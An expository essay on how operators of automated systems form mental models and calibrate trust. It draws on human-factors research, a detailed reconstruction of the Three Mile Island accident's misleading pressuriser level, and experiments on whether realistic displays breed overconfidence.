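# Mental models, overtrust and display design for operators of complex automated systems

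## What is an operator's mental model, and when is trust too high?

Operators of automated systems, such as pilots, ships' officers and power-station staff, supervise machines that largely run themselves but that they may have to take over. They know these machines mainly through displays. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, have long argued over how attractive and easy to use those displays should be. An easy display helps in routine operation, but it may also lead operators to believe that they can run a complex system by intuition. That intuition could be badly wrong when the system enters a state its designers did not plan for.

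### Supervisory control

Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. The operator sets a goal (an altitude, a course, a power level), leaves the moment-to-moment adjustments to an automatic controller, watches the result, and steps in if something goes wrong. The textbook chapter *Automation* lists much the same duties: delegating tasks, supervising them, and intervening if needed.

Operators rarely need to step in, but their ability to do so is a large part of the reason for keeping them. Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pointed out in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) that highly automated plants do not need people to control their normal, planned functions, but still depend on a large staff to maintain the conditions for normal operation and cope with unplanned events.

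An operator who supervises an automated process also sees it through a screen, which shows only what the designers chose to measure and display. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) quotes a boiler operator from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computerised workplaces. The operator, who used to judge the boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells."

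### Mental models

A person who operates a system through a display needs some idea of the system behind it. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry a small-scale model of the outside world in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. This internal picture is now usually called a mental model. An operator uses it to explain what the system is doing and to predict what it will do next. Control theory gives a separate reason to expect operators to have one. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, cite a result from linear systems theory that every good controller must either be or possess a model of what it controls.

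The designer shapes this model only indirectly, through the system the operator uses. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, distinguishes the designer's conception of the system (the Design Model), the user's conception (the User's Model), and the physical system, including its knobs, displays, manuals and error messages (the System Image). Users build their model by interpreting the System Image, and if it misleads them, the designer's better understanding does not help.

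Norman's example is his own refrigerator, which had two compartments and two controls, one labelled "freezer" and the other "fresh food". The labels were easy to read, but they wrongly suggested that each control set the temperature of its own compartment independently. The two controls interacted, and Norman suspected that the refrigerator had a single cooling unit and a single thermostat, with one control adjusting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. The temperatures took 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, which made it nearly impossible to find this out by trial.

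Norman adds that mental models are neither complete nor accurate, though they guide much of what people do. A model of anything as large as a power station could hardly be complete. In *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* (1990), the engineering psychologist Neville Moray tried to define this simplification precisely by treating the operator's model as a homomorphic map of the real system. A homomorphism may merge many elements of the original into one, but it preserves the relations among them, and the relation that matters here is "is caused by".

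Suppose that a cooling circuit has two pumps and a valve, and that the operator thinks of all three as "the cooling". If the pumps fail, the temperature rises, as the operator would expect from a loss of cooling. The simplified model gives the right answer with much less to remember.

Moray describes several ways an operator's mental model can go wrong. The operator may have connected causes and effects wrongly from the start. The operator may need to reason back from "the cooling" to one particular component, and find three candidates in the model with no way to choose between them. Or the plant may change, so that the model no longer fits it. The last case is the troubling one for supervisory control, because the operator has done nothing wrong and may feel as well informed as before.

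### Skill, rule and knowledge

People sometimes act without consulting a mental model. Rasmussen distinguishes three levels at which people control their behaviour, each involving a different amount of explicit reasoning.

Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. A rider may decide to take care on a slippery road but cannot explain how to balance. In rule-based behaviour, a person follows a stored procedure learned from experience, other people or written instructions. Someone cooking from a recipe does this, and can usually state the rules. Knowledge-based behaviour begins where no rule fits. The person has to state the goal explicitly, think up possible plans and test them, either by trial and error or in the head, where Craik's small-scale model is useful. For example, a cook whose oven fails after the dough has risen might use knowledge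 of what heat does to bread to work out whether a covered pan on the stove would serve instead.

One instrument can serve all three levels. Rasmussen imagines a meter that shows the flow through a pipe. An operator who is holding the flow steady treats the gap between needle and set point as an error to correct, continuously and without much thought. The same operator may also use the meter as a cue for a rule, such as recalibrating it if the needle is in the wrong place when the valve is shut. If the reading is still wrong after recalibration, the rule no longer helps, and the operator has to think about pipes and fluid and consider that there may be a leak. In Rasmussen's view, the level generally depends much more on what the person expects and intends than on the form of the display, and people find it hard to switch from one way of reading to another.

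Intuition is mainly recognition, in which the operator sees a pattern and knows what to do. It belongs to the lower two levels, skill-based and rule-based behaviour, which Vicente and Rasmussen group together as perception and contrast with analytical problem solving. They note that Kenneth Hammond and colleagues, who studied the judgements of highway engineers, called the same two modes "intuition" and "analysis". The match with ordinary speech is imperfect, since someone who works through an unfamiliar checklist line by line is following rules but hardly acting on intuition.

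Recognition is fast and takes little effort, while analysis is slow, laborious and more prone to error because working memory is small. But Vicente and Rasmussen point out that recognition works only in familiar situations, because the operator must already have learned what the situation looks like.

### The design envelope

Vicente and Rasmussen sort events by how new they are, first to operators and then to designers, and treat the classes as areas along a continuum.

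| Class of event | Have operators met it often? | Did designers foresee it? | What the operator can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Yes | Yes | Practised skill |
| Unfamiliar but anticipated | No | Yes | A procedure, decision aid or automatic controller |
| Unanticipated | No | No | Improvisation |

An engine failure on take-off is an example of the middle row. Most airline pilots will rarely or never experience one outside a simulator, but manufacturers and airlines have prepared for it in detail. Unlike an unanticipated event, it lies inside the design envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers designed the system, its instruments and its procedures.

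Nuclear engineers work from a list of design-basis events, the accidents a plant must withstand. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that no such list can be complete, a point they take from the task force that drew lessons from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The list includes only representative types of scenario that designers judged likely and severe enough to consider. An event can therefore be missing because someone misjudged its likelihood or severity, or because nobody thought of it. A longer list could still omit events because it would depend on the same kind of judgement.

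A common way to design a display is to select a set of events, work out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one, and put that information on the panel. This method makes no provision for events outside the set, so Vicente and Rasmussen proposed ecological interfaces, which show the plant's physical and functional limits.

Vicente and Rasmussen call unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They cite reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, in which the errors that caused accidents arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. These reviews are decent evidence about accidents but weaker evidence about how well operators handle unforeseen events, because they start from accidents and so leave out the events that operators dealt with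 successfully.

### Trust and overtrust

If nobody can hold a complete model of a complex system, operators must rely on controllers that they only partly understand. Lee and See think trust guides that reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. This attitude differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to set it up.

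A person's trust is too high when it exceeds what the automation can do. This is called overtrust, and the match between trust and capability is called calibration. Lee and See add that good trust should also be specific, meaning that it should apply to particular functions and modes (settings that determine what an input or reading means) and change as the automation's capability changes.

Trust tends to lag behind such changes. Lee and See describe a time-series analysis by John Lee and Neville Moray of people running a simulated process plant, in which a first-order differential equation could account for the way trust changed after faults. The simplest equation of that type is

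dT/dt = (C − T)/τ

where T is trust, C is the system's current capability on the same scale, and τ is a time constant that sets how slowly trust adjusts. If capability drops suddenly, T begins too high and closes the gap exponentially. Lee and Moray's fuller time-series model, fitted to reliance, explained between 60% and 86% of the variance in how people used the automation. The equation also assumes that the operator can see the drop. An operator whose trust was well calibrated all morning can be overtrusting by the afternoon without any change of mind, simply because the system has left its design envelope and the display gives no sign of it.

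It matters, then, what the trust rests on. Lee and See name three bases:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, including its record so far.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent.

A long record of good performance is evidence of how the automation behaves in the conditions where it was used. Outside the design envelope, that record may be of very little use, and the operator is better served by knowing the automation's process (how it works) and purpose (what it was designed to do). Both are harder to learn by watching than performance is.

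Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), name two results of badly calibrated trust: "misuse", which is overreliance on automation, and "disuse", which is neglect of it, commonly caused by false alarms. They reserve "abuse" for designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people left in charge. Misuse can show up as poor monitoring, called complacency, or as biased decisions, called automation bias. Complacency is checking the automation less than its real risk of failure warrants. Automation bias is following automated advice, or missing what the automation does not flag, instead of examining the evidence. Later experiments on complacency tried to pin down how much checking is warranted. Checking takes time and attention, so an operator who looks only occasionally at a very reliable controller, and so misses its one failure, may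 have been monitoring sensibly.

Trust can also depend on things with no obvious connection to a system's capability. Lee and See review considerable evidence that an interface's surface features affect trust. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on its "real world feel", which included its speed of response and photographs of the organisation. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Cool colours and a balanced layout could also raise trust. These judgements came from web users, who had little other information, unlike an operator with ten years at the same plant. But Lee and See report a similar pattern with automation that helps people detect targets, where more realistic images increased both trust and reliance on the automation's cues.

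### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

An operator who feels comfortable in front of a display may hold any of three beliefs: that they understand the system, that the automation will cope, or that they could cope if it did not. Only the second is trust in Lee and See's sense. The first concerns the operator's mental model, and the third concerns their skill.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how understanding relates to trust. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust that begin with an accurate mental model that lets the operator understand and predict the system, and then consider whether the system performs its tasks correctly. On that view, trust depends on understanding. Lee and See think trust matters most where full understanding is impractical. They cite an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which operators who had read a description of the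 automation's purpose began with high trust. People can evidently trust a controller before they have had much chance to learn how it behaves. Conversely, operators will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

Operators' confidence in their own ability is separate from their trust in automation. In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, trust was specific to each controller and independent of self-confidence, and both were needed to explain reliance. People tended towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low. Self-confidence is also not a reliable guide to skill. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, even though the researchers had based the system's performance on the participants' own behaviour and the two performed equally well.

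These beliefs lead to different mistakes. An operator who wrongly thinks the automation will cope may not look at the evidence in time. One who wrongly thinks they understand the system may look at the evidence but diagnose the wrong fault. An operator with too much faith in their own skill may switch off a controller that was working, or let a bad situation run on, expecting to rescue it. Researchers also need to measure these beliefs differently. A trust questionnaire gives evidence about the belief that the automation will cope, while a count of manual takeovers records reliance, which varies with trust, self-confidence and workload. To find out whether operators overestimate their understanding, an experimenter has to ask them what the system will do next and how sure they are, then compare both answers with what it does.

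## When can intuition control a complex system?

Intuition works by recognition, so it is only as good as the experience behind it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to say what kind of experience is good enough. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had studied professionals who relied on it and did well. They expected to disagree about a great deal but mostly agreed.

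### Regularity and practice

In his early research, Klein studied commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to list and compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two that Klein and colleagues had expected them to compare. A commander recognised the kind of fire from patterns learned over more than a decade of real and imagined fires, and thought of a plausible action. The commander then imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. If it did not, the commander adjusted it or tried the next idea.

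Kahneman had a formative experience in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt sure that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Reports from the officer school showed that his predictions were close to worthless, but his feeling of certainty remained.

Kahneman and Klein explain the difference by two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, such as early signs that a burning building will collapse. People must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment may still involve chance. Poker qualifies because a skilled player makes better bets, even though some of them lose. The conditions are not very controversial. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s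 that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made the predictions come true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such environments "wicked".

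### From routine work to the unforeseen event

Normal operation of a plant or an aircraft largely meets both conditions, because the instruments respond the same way day after day and the operator sees the results. In a highly automated system, the practice condition is less fully met than the other, because the automatic controller does most of the controlling.

Operators rehearse emergencies mainly in simulators, so they learn how the simulator behaves. This is fine if the simulator reproduces the relevant physics and the instructors vary the faults. But if every leak in the simulator makes a certain gauge fall, trainees will learn from excellent feedback that leaks do this, whether or not every leak in the plant does.

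Operators cannot practice handling a specific event that nobody anticipated. But a plant in an unforeseen state still obeys the laws of physics, so its behavior can still be regular, and the panel may well show valid cues to what is happening. Kahneman and Klein discuss a similar case, in which firefighters enter a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. They class this as a lack of opportunity to learn, not as an unpredictable environment. An operator may be worse off than a complete beginner, because the old cues are all still there but some now mean something different.

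Operators may experience nothing that signals the change. According to Kahneman and Klein, people can't tell a correct intuition from a faulty one by how it feels. Confidence often depends much more on whether the available information is consistent than on how good it is, so weak, redundant evidence tends to make people overconfident. Control rooms contain plenty of redundant evidence. Three gauges that agree about a water level are good evidence of the level, but their agreement doesn't support any particular explanation of why the water is there.

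Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, in their example, may be good at judging hard figures such as accounts receivable but much less good at spotting signs of fraud. Neither the professionals nor anyone watching them can easily see where their skill ends. An operator with twenty years of experience has good reason to be confident about the plant in its usual states, but could easily carry that confidence into states where it has no basis.

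### Stocks, flows and delays

Many of the quantities that operators control are stocks, which build up or run down over time, such as the water in a tank or the heat in a furnace. A stock S changes according to the difference between what comes in and what goes out:

dS/dt = inflow − outflow

People are surprisingly bad at applying this. In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave students at MIT's business school graphs of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the amount of water in it over time. In the easier version, the inflow jumped between two constant values. If 75 litres a minute run in and 50 run out, the tub gains 25 litres a minute, and the task needed no harder arithmetic than that. The students earned roughly three-quarters of the available marks on this version, and about half when the inflow rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern.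 A typical mistake was to give the water level the same shape as the inflow, so that it began to fall as soon as the inflow did. The level actually keeps rising until the inflow drops below the outflow.

Trouble reading graphs explains little of this. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) showed participants a graph of people entering and leaving a department store. More than nine in ten could say when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the most people were inside. People can therefore find a display easy to read and still misunderstand the system. Other researchers gave variations of the tasks to students of engineering, medicine, biology and the humanities and found broadly similar results. Among people with medical training, performance did not correlate with age or length of training.

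These errors can be reduced, however. Fischer and Gonzalez (2016), in *Making Sense of Dynamic Systems*, gave 148 people a standard problem of this kind and found fewer errors when the format drew attention to the overall pattern instead of single points. A perceptual exercise that encouraged people to look at the whole also helped. More basically, these paper tasks measure reasoning without feedback, so they do not show how people would control a real bathtub, where they can watch the water and turn off the tap.

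Watching helps less when the effect of an action comes late. Dietrich Dörner's *The Logic of Failure* (1989) describes an experiment in which participants controlled the temperature of a supermarket's cold store by hand after its automatic control had failed. They had a thermometer and a dial, and the temperature responded to the dial only after a delay. Many participants saw no effect, turned the dial further, overshot, and then overcorrected in the other direction. Some invented superstitious rules about which numbers on the dial worked. They had continuous feedback, but because of the delay they tended to attribute temperature changes to the wrong action.

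Dörner's best-known study put 48 participants in charge of Lohhausen, a simulated town with around 2,000 variables, for ten simulated years. Some ran it well and others ruined it. Both groups formed hypotheses about how the town worked, but the successful participants were more likely to test theirs, while the others tended to treat a plausible idea as established. Dörner's group also found that experienced business executives did better than students in a simulation of a region of West African nomads. Executives also differ from students in age and selection, so experience may not explain the result, but it still counts against the idea that nearly everyone fails at such tasks. All these studies measured performance and did not establish how confident the unsuccessful participants were.

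### Three Mile Island

The main elements of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, were a stock of water, a hidden outflow and an indirect measure of what was left. In a pressurised-water reactor like the one involved, water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, and high pressure keeps it from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, connected to this loop, controls the pressure. It holds water with steam above it, and in normal operation the rest of the loop is full of liquid. Operators normally used the water level in the pressuriser as an indication of how much water the whole system contained (Anderson, 1986, *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications*).

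Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, with the plant's second reactor at 97% power, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically. With less heat leaving, the reactor's cooling water warmed and expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened to reduce it. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Radioactive decay continued to produce heat, as it does after any shutdown. So far everything had gone as designed, except that closed valves kept emergency feedwater from the steam generators for eight minutes, which made no significant difference to the outcome.

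The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, when the pressure had fallen far enough, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position.

Water and steam were now escaping through the top of the pressuriser. The water level there dipped, then started to climb within the first minute while the pressure kept falling. At two minutes the low pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which was the right response to a leak, and they injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute.

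The operators had been trained never to let the system "go solid", meaning never to let the pressuriser fill completely with water, because the pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion. About two and a half minutes after injection began, Edward Frederick, one of the two control-room operators, shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Frederick later told the official inquiry that the rising water level had made him think the injection was excessive. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, likewise concluded that the operators had apparently stopped the injection too early because of the level reading.

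Five and a half minutes into the accident, the water in the loop reached its boiling point. Steam formed and pushed water into the pressuriser, and the level went off the top of the scale. The operators responded by draining more water from the system.

The crew had familiar explanations for other signs of a leak. The pipe from the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), although one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the crew were used to readings near 200, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the rest to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled water in the reactor building's sump, but about a hundred alarms had already gone off in the first few minutes. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at a quarter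 to five and was puzzled by the combination of high level and low pressure. He told the inquiry that level and pressure "have always performed consistently."

The large pumps circulating the cooling water began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators shut them down to prevent damage. After the last pumps stopped, about 100 minutes into the accident, the remaining steam and water separated and the water level dropped towards the core. By then some 32,000 gallons, over a third of the system's capacity, had escaped. Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened, but the operators didn't restart full injection for nearly another hour. At the worst point, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water, and parts of it reached 3,500°F (about 1,900°C) or more.

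### Why the level misled

After the accident, investigators struggled to believe that the gauge had read "full" with so much water gone, and several argued that it must have been broken. Anderson examined four proposed faults, including boiling in the gauge's reference lines and heat damage to its transmitters, and found that none could account for the readings. The gauge was correct to within about 4% of its range. The operators had checked it themselves 43 minutes into the accident by asking for the output of all three level transmitters, which agreed closely.

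The mistake lay in the step from the level to the total amount of water. Let W be the volume of liquid in the whole system, V the volume of the loop outside the pressuriser, and B the volume of any steam in that loop. The liquid in the pressuriser, P, is whatever does not fit in the rest:

P = W − (V − B)

While the loop contains no steam, B is zero and V is constant, so P rises and falls with W, litre for litre, and "high level means enough water" is a sound rule. Once steam forms in the loop, P also depends on B, and the level will rise if the volume of steam grows faster than the water escapes. The figures below are invented but roughly the right size for this reactor, and they ignore the expansion of water as it heats. The loop holds 300 cubic metres and the pressuriser about 40.

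| State of the system | Total liquid (m³) | Steam in the loop (m³) | Liquid in the loop (m³) | Liquid in the pressuriser (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 320 | 0 | 300 | 20 |
| Small leak, no boiling | 310 | 0 | 300 | 10 |
| Larger leak, with boiling | 290 | 45 | 255 | 35 |

In the second row, the system has lost 10 cubic metres of water and the pressuriser level has dropped. In the third, it has lost 30 cubic metres, but the pressuriser is nearly full. An operator who sees only the last column would add water in the second case and drain water in the third.

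The position of the leak made the problem worse. The open valve was at the top of the pressuriser, so the flow towards it carried water from the loop into the tank. According to Anderson's calculations, after the water in the loop had dropped below the pipe to the pressuriser, steam rushing up that pipe could still hold much of the water in the tank.

The panel showed both pressure and temperature, which together could have distinguished the two leaks. Water's boiling point depends on its pressure, so the two readings would have shown that the loop was at boiling point and that the level no longer measured the total amount of water. But the operators were not in the habit of combining them. NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A*, issued after the accident, required plants whose automatic injection waited for both low pressure and low level to start it on low pressure alone. This replaced one simple rule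 with another that held over a wider range of conditions, without requiring operators to work out the physics during an emergency.

Whether the accident was truly unanticipated is debatable. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, and the operators there also cut injection when they saw a high level. That reactor was at very low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, warned that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core, and proposed that operators stop injection only if the water was also safely below its boiling point. The advice did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island. So at least one person had foreseen the event, although the plant's panel, procedures and training did not provide for it. Vicente and Rasmussen take the accident as proof that traditional control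 rooms give operators too little information in unanticipated sequences, and that description seems fair for the people in the room.

In the accident, trained operators acted on a single, easily read cue that had worked well for them before, and they kept to their interpretation for more than two hours while other instruments indicated a leak. The accident is poor evidence that attractive displays cause overconfidence, because the control room was hard to use. Craig Faust, the other control-room operator, told the inquiry that he had wanted to throw the alarm panel away.

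### Improvising in a novel emergency

Researchers who study naturalistic decision making, or how experienced people make decisions in their normal working conditions, would object that this account makes experts sound more rigid than they are. On their view, experts can sense intuitively when to stop relying on intuition. Klein regards the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians sense that a case fits no category they know and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. The fire commanders also tested their first idea mentally before acting on it.

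Some well-known rescues support this. When an oxygen tank exploded on the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, engineers on the ground worked out how to fit the command module's square air-purifying canisters to the lunar module's system, using materials the astronauts had on board. In 1989 the crew of a United Airlines DC-10 that had lost all its hydraulics steered it to an airport using engine thrust, and more than half of the people on board survived the crash landing.

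In both cases the people involved quickly knew that something was badly wrong and that normal procedures would not be enough. They could also test their ideas. The engineers tried the adapter on the ground before the astronauts built one, and the pilots could feel how the aircraft responded to each change of thrust. And they had help, from mission control in one case and from an instructor pilot who happened to be a passenger in the other. Their solutions were new, but they relied on parts and relationships that the experts already understood well.

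The crew at Three Mile Island had much less to guide them. The emergency looked at first like an ordinary shutdown with too much water, and when they cut the injection, the level stayed high, so they saw no prompt sign of their error. Accounts differ on how they came to close the backup valve. A Babcock & Wilcox representative had asked about it in a conference call shortly after six, and Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it. Either would have been looking at the problem afresh. But Frederick also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

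It is much harder to say how often experts improvise successfully. Kahneman and Klein note that naturalistic researchers usually identify experts by the judgement of their peers and a history of good outcomes, and much of the evidence comes from interviewing them about particular incidents. This is a good way to learn how capable people think, but it cannot give a success rate, partly because successful rescues are more likely to become well known. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to put many crews through the same unfamiliar fault and count both successes and failures.

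## Do realistic, easy displays make people overconfident?

Most of the evidence on how attractive, easy displays affect people's confidence comes from experiments. Smallman and St. John, two psychologists who tested displays for the US Navy, thought that such displays could do real harm. In *Naive Realism* (2005), they reported that people preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but often did worse. A realistic display imitates how a scene looks (for example, a three-dimensional view of terrain) or how it unfolds in time (for example, a replay).

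### Why a lifelike picture seems easy

Smallman and St. John use "naive realism" to mean misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. (Philosophers use the same name for a theory of perception.) Their explanation is that ordinary seeing feels easy because the world appears as soon as people open their eyes, accurate because things seem to be just as they look, and complete because nothing in view seems to be missing. People therefore tend to imagine that the eyes take in a scene and the brain plays it back on an inner screen. If vision worked that way, designers would only need to supply a faithful picture.

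Perception is difficult, and the brain relies on assumptions. A bump lit from above and a hollow lit from below produce the same shading, for example, and the brain assumes that the light comes from above. If you turn a picture of bumps upside down, they look like hollows. Perception also takes in surprisingly little. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, someone stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. Two men then carried a door between the questioner and the pedestrian, and a different person took the questioner's place behind it. Most of the pedestrians didn't notice the change.

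These errors usually do no harm. People judge distance well within arm's reach, because their own movements give them constant feedback. Their judgement gets worse farther away, but they seldom find out. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, people have a lifetime of practice at looking at distant things but little of the feedback that would make their confidence reliable. An operator misled in this way overrates their own understanding, but may not overrate the automation.

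### Distances, symbols and missed changes

Errors in judging distance in a perspective view are the clearest case, because they follow from geometry. In a review of research on visual displays, Hegarty (2011) explains that widths on the screen shrink in proportion to distance, while depths shrink in proportion to distance squared. People seem to assume that both shrink at the slower rate.

If two square fields are the same size but one is twice as far away, the far field appears half as wide and about a quarter as deep on the screen. A viewer who expects its depth to have halved, like its width, will judge the field to be only half as deep as it really is. Under the same assumption, the midpoint of ground running from 100 to 400 metres away would appear to be at 200 metres instead of 250. Smallman and colleagues found this error in 71% of the line drawings they collected from psychology students.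 Hegarty adds that stereoscopic viewing does not correct the error, since people also make it when they look at the real world.

Operators can misjudge distances without being overconfident. In *Spatial Awareness Biases*, Wickens (2002) points out that operators who know about a bias can allow for it. For example, a pilot who knows she judges distance poorly may keep farther from a hazard. Wickens found signs of such caution when people, including air traffic controllers, estimated how soon two objects would meet. But he found no data showing that operators leave extra room when a small-scale map makes separations hard to see. The direction of the error also matters. Underestimating the distance to a mountain may keep a pilot safe, but underestimating a drift off course makes it seem less urgent. In one experiment Wickens reviews, pilots did hold their sideways position less accurately when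 the display showed that direction as depth.

Realistic icons caused a different difficulty. Navy users often praised miniature three-dimensional pictures of ships and aircraft, and expected them to help. In tests of naming, memory and visual search, however, they consistently identified objects better with conventional military symbols. Smallman and St. John give three reasons:

- Many real aircraft look alike, and so do their miniatures, whereas the designers of military symbols made them easy to tell apart.
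- A picture makes one feature carry several meanings. Two aircraft icons may seem to point the same way although one is flying level to the southeast and the other is descending to the east.
- The viewer has to separate what an object is from where it is, because an icon's shape and size on the screen change with its angle and distance.

The same researchers also tried caricatured icons, which kept a familiar look but dropped unnecessary detail. These icons did very well on both preference and performance, so appeal itself was not the problem.

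Smallman and St. John found that people also overrated their ability to notice changes. Users monitoring a busy tactical display were unlikely to detect changes that had happened during an interruption, and even while they were actively watching, their detection could be close to chance. A tool called CHEX, which automatically detected important changes and listed them in a table, cut response times by as much as 80% and reduced misses to zero.

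The researchers then compared the table with an instant replay, which let users watch the missed period again at high speed. The replay was worse than having no tool, because users missed new changes while they watched the old ones. Many participants, as well as colleagues in human factors, had expected it to be useful.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of realism. The table detected changes automatically, while replay users had to find them themselves, so an unrealistic replay might have failed too. What the participants expected is better evidence for the theory, because they thought seeing the events again would be enough and undervalued the tool that identified the changes. Smallman and St. John were also summarising their own research for practitioners, and they give few details about sample sizes or how large the differences were.

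### Terrain, weather and land management

Smallman and a colleague later tested the theory in two experiments. Participants laid hidden routes across a landscape, and also judged such routes, using displays that varied in realism. Before and after the task, they said which display they thought was best. Most wanted more realism than they needed. A less detailed picture made it easier to lay a well-concealed route because it brought out the broad shape of the ground.

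In the first experiment, participants could learn how well they were doing only from the task itself. Those with high spatial ability adjusted their opinion of the displays, but those with low ability did not. In the second, the researchers gave explicit feedback, and the low-ability group adjusted as well. People can therefore unlearn the preference, but in an emergency explicit feedback may come only after the damage is done.

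Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012), in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, ran three experiments with weather maps. In the first, undergraduates answered questions using maps with varying numbers of irrelevant variables and judged which maps would work best. The extra variables made them slower and less accurate, yet they favoured the more complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. In the second, eye tracking showed that students fixated more often on both relevant and irrelevant areas of these maps. In the third, experienced meteorologists were as likely as students to prefer realistic geography, and more likely to add weather variables they did not need. Like the students, they were slower and less accurate with the complex maps.

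So expertise did not remove the preference. But the students picked the worse maps only about a third of the time, so the preference for realism was far from universal. Choosing a cluttered map also doesn't show that a meteorologist would forecast a storm by intuition. A professional may reasonably want the extra variables in case they need them for the next question.

*Evaluating the Effect of Display Realism on Natural Resource Decision Making* (Chong, 2018) came closer to measuring confidence. Forty students used both a flat map and a three-dimensional one draped with aerial photographs to rank sites for a land-management task that did not require elevation data. Half were graduate students with experience of the field and of mapping software, and half were undergraduates without it. The 38 participants whose results counted took about 19% longer with the three-dimensional map, but neither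 their accuracy nor their confidence differed significantly between the two maps.

Participants were poor at judging how well they had done. Only 12 correctly identified the display on which they had been most accurate. Sixteen thought it was the three-dimensional one and 11 chose the flat map. Chong counts 13 of the 16 as examples of naive realism, but the paper is inconsistent about whether these 13 had done better with the flat map or equally well with both, and the average score was slightly higher in three dimensions. Most of them had also used the three-dimensional map second, so they may have assumed that they had improved with practice. With unlimited time and a bonus for correct answers, nearly everyone scored so highly that the study could hardly have found a difference in accuracy.

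There is stronger evidence that realism harms performance on some map tasks. In *The effects of visual realism, spatial abilities, and competition on performance*, 104 men watched a dot travel along a route and recalled the route more accurately from an abstract road map than from a satellite image. That experiment, too, is mainly about performance, and lower performance alone does not show overconfidence, which requires confidence to exceed performance.

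### Realism and reliance on automation

*Display signaling in augmented reality* (Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens, 2001) reports one of the closest tests of whether realism changes how people use automation. Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets in terrain shown at two levels of realism. An automatic cue pointed out some of the targets and was correct either every time or 75% of the time.

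The cue helped people find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cue was less reliable. Greater realism made people rely more on the cue when it was reliable.

This is apparently the target-detection result that Lee and See cite as evidence that realistic images raise trust. But two other accounts of what seems to be the same experiment, or a very similar one, are more cautious. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) reports that realism did not directly influence trust in the display. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) attributes the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see in the more detailed scene.

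That explanation changes what the result means, because relying more on a perfectly reliable cue is not overtrust as far as the cued targets are concerned. Suppose that, without a cue, an operator finds 70% of the targets in a simple scene but only 50% in a detailed one, where rocks and bushes hide them. A cue that is always right helps more in the detailed scene, so a sensible operator will use it more there without trusting it any more than before. The danger is that an operator who follows the cue closely may overlook targets it does not mark.

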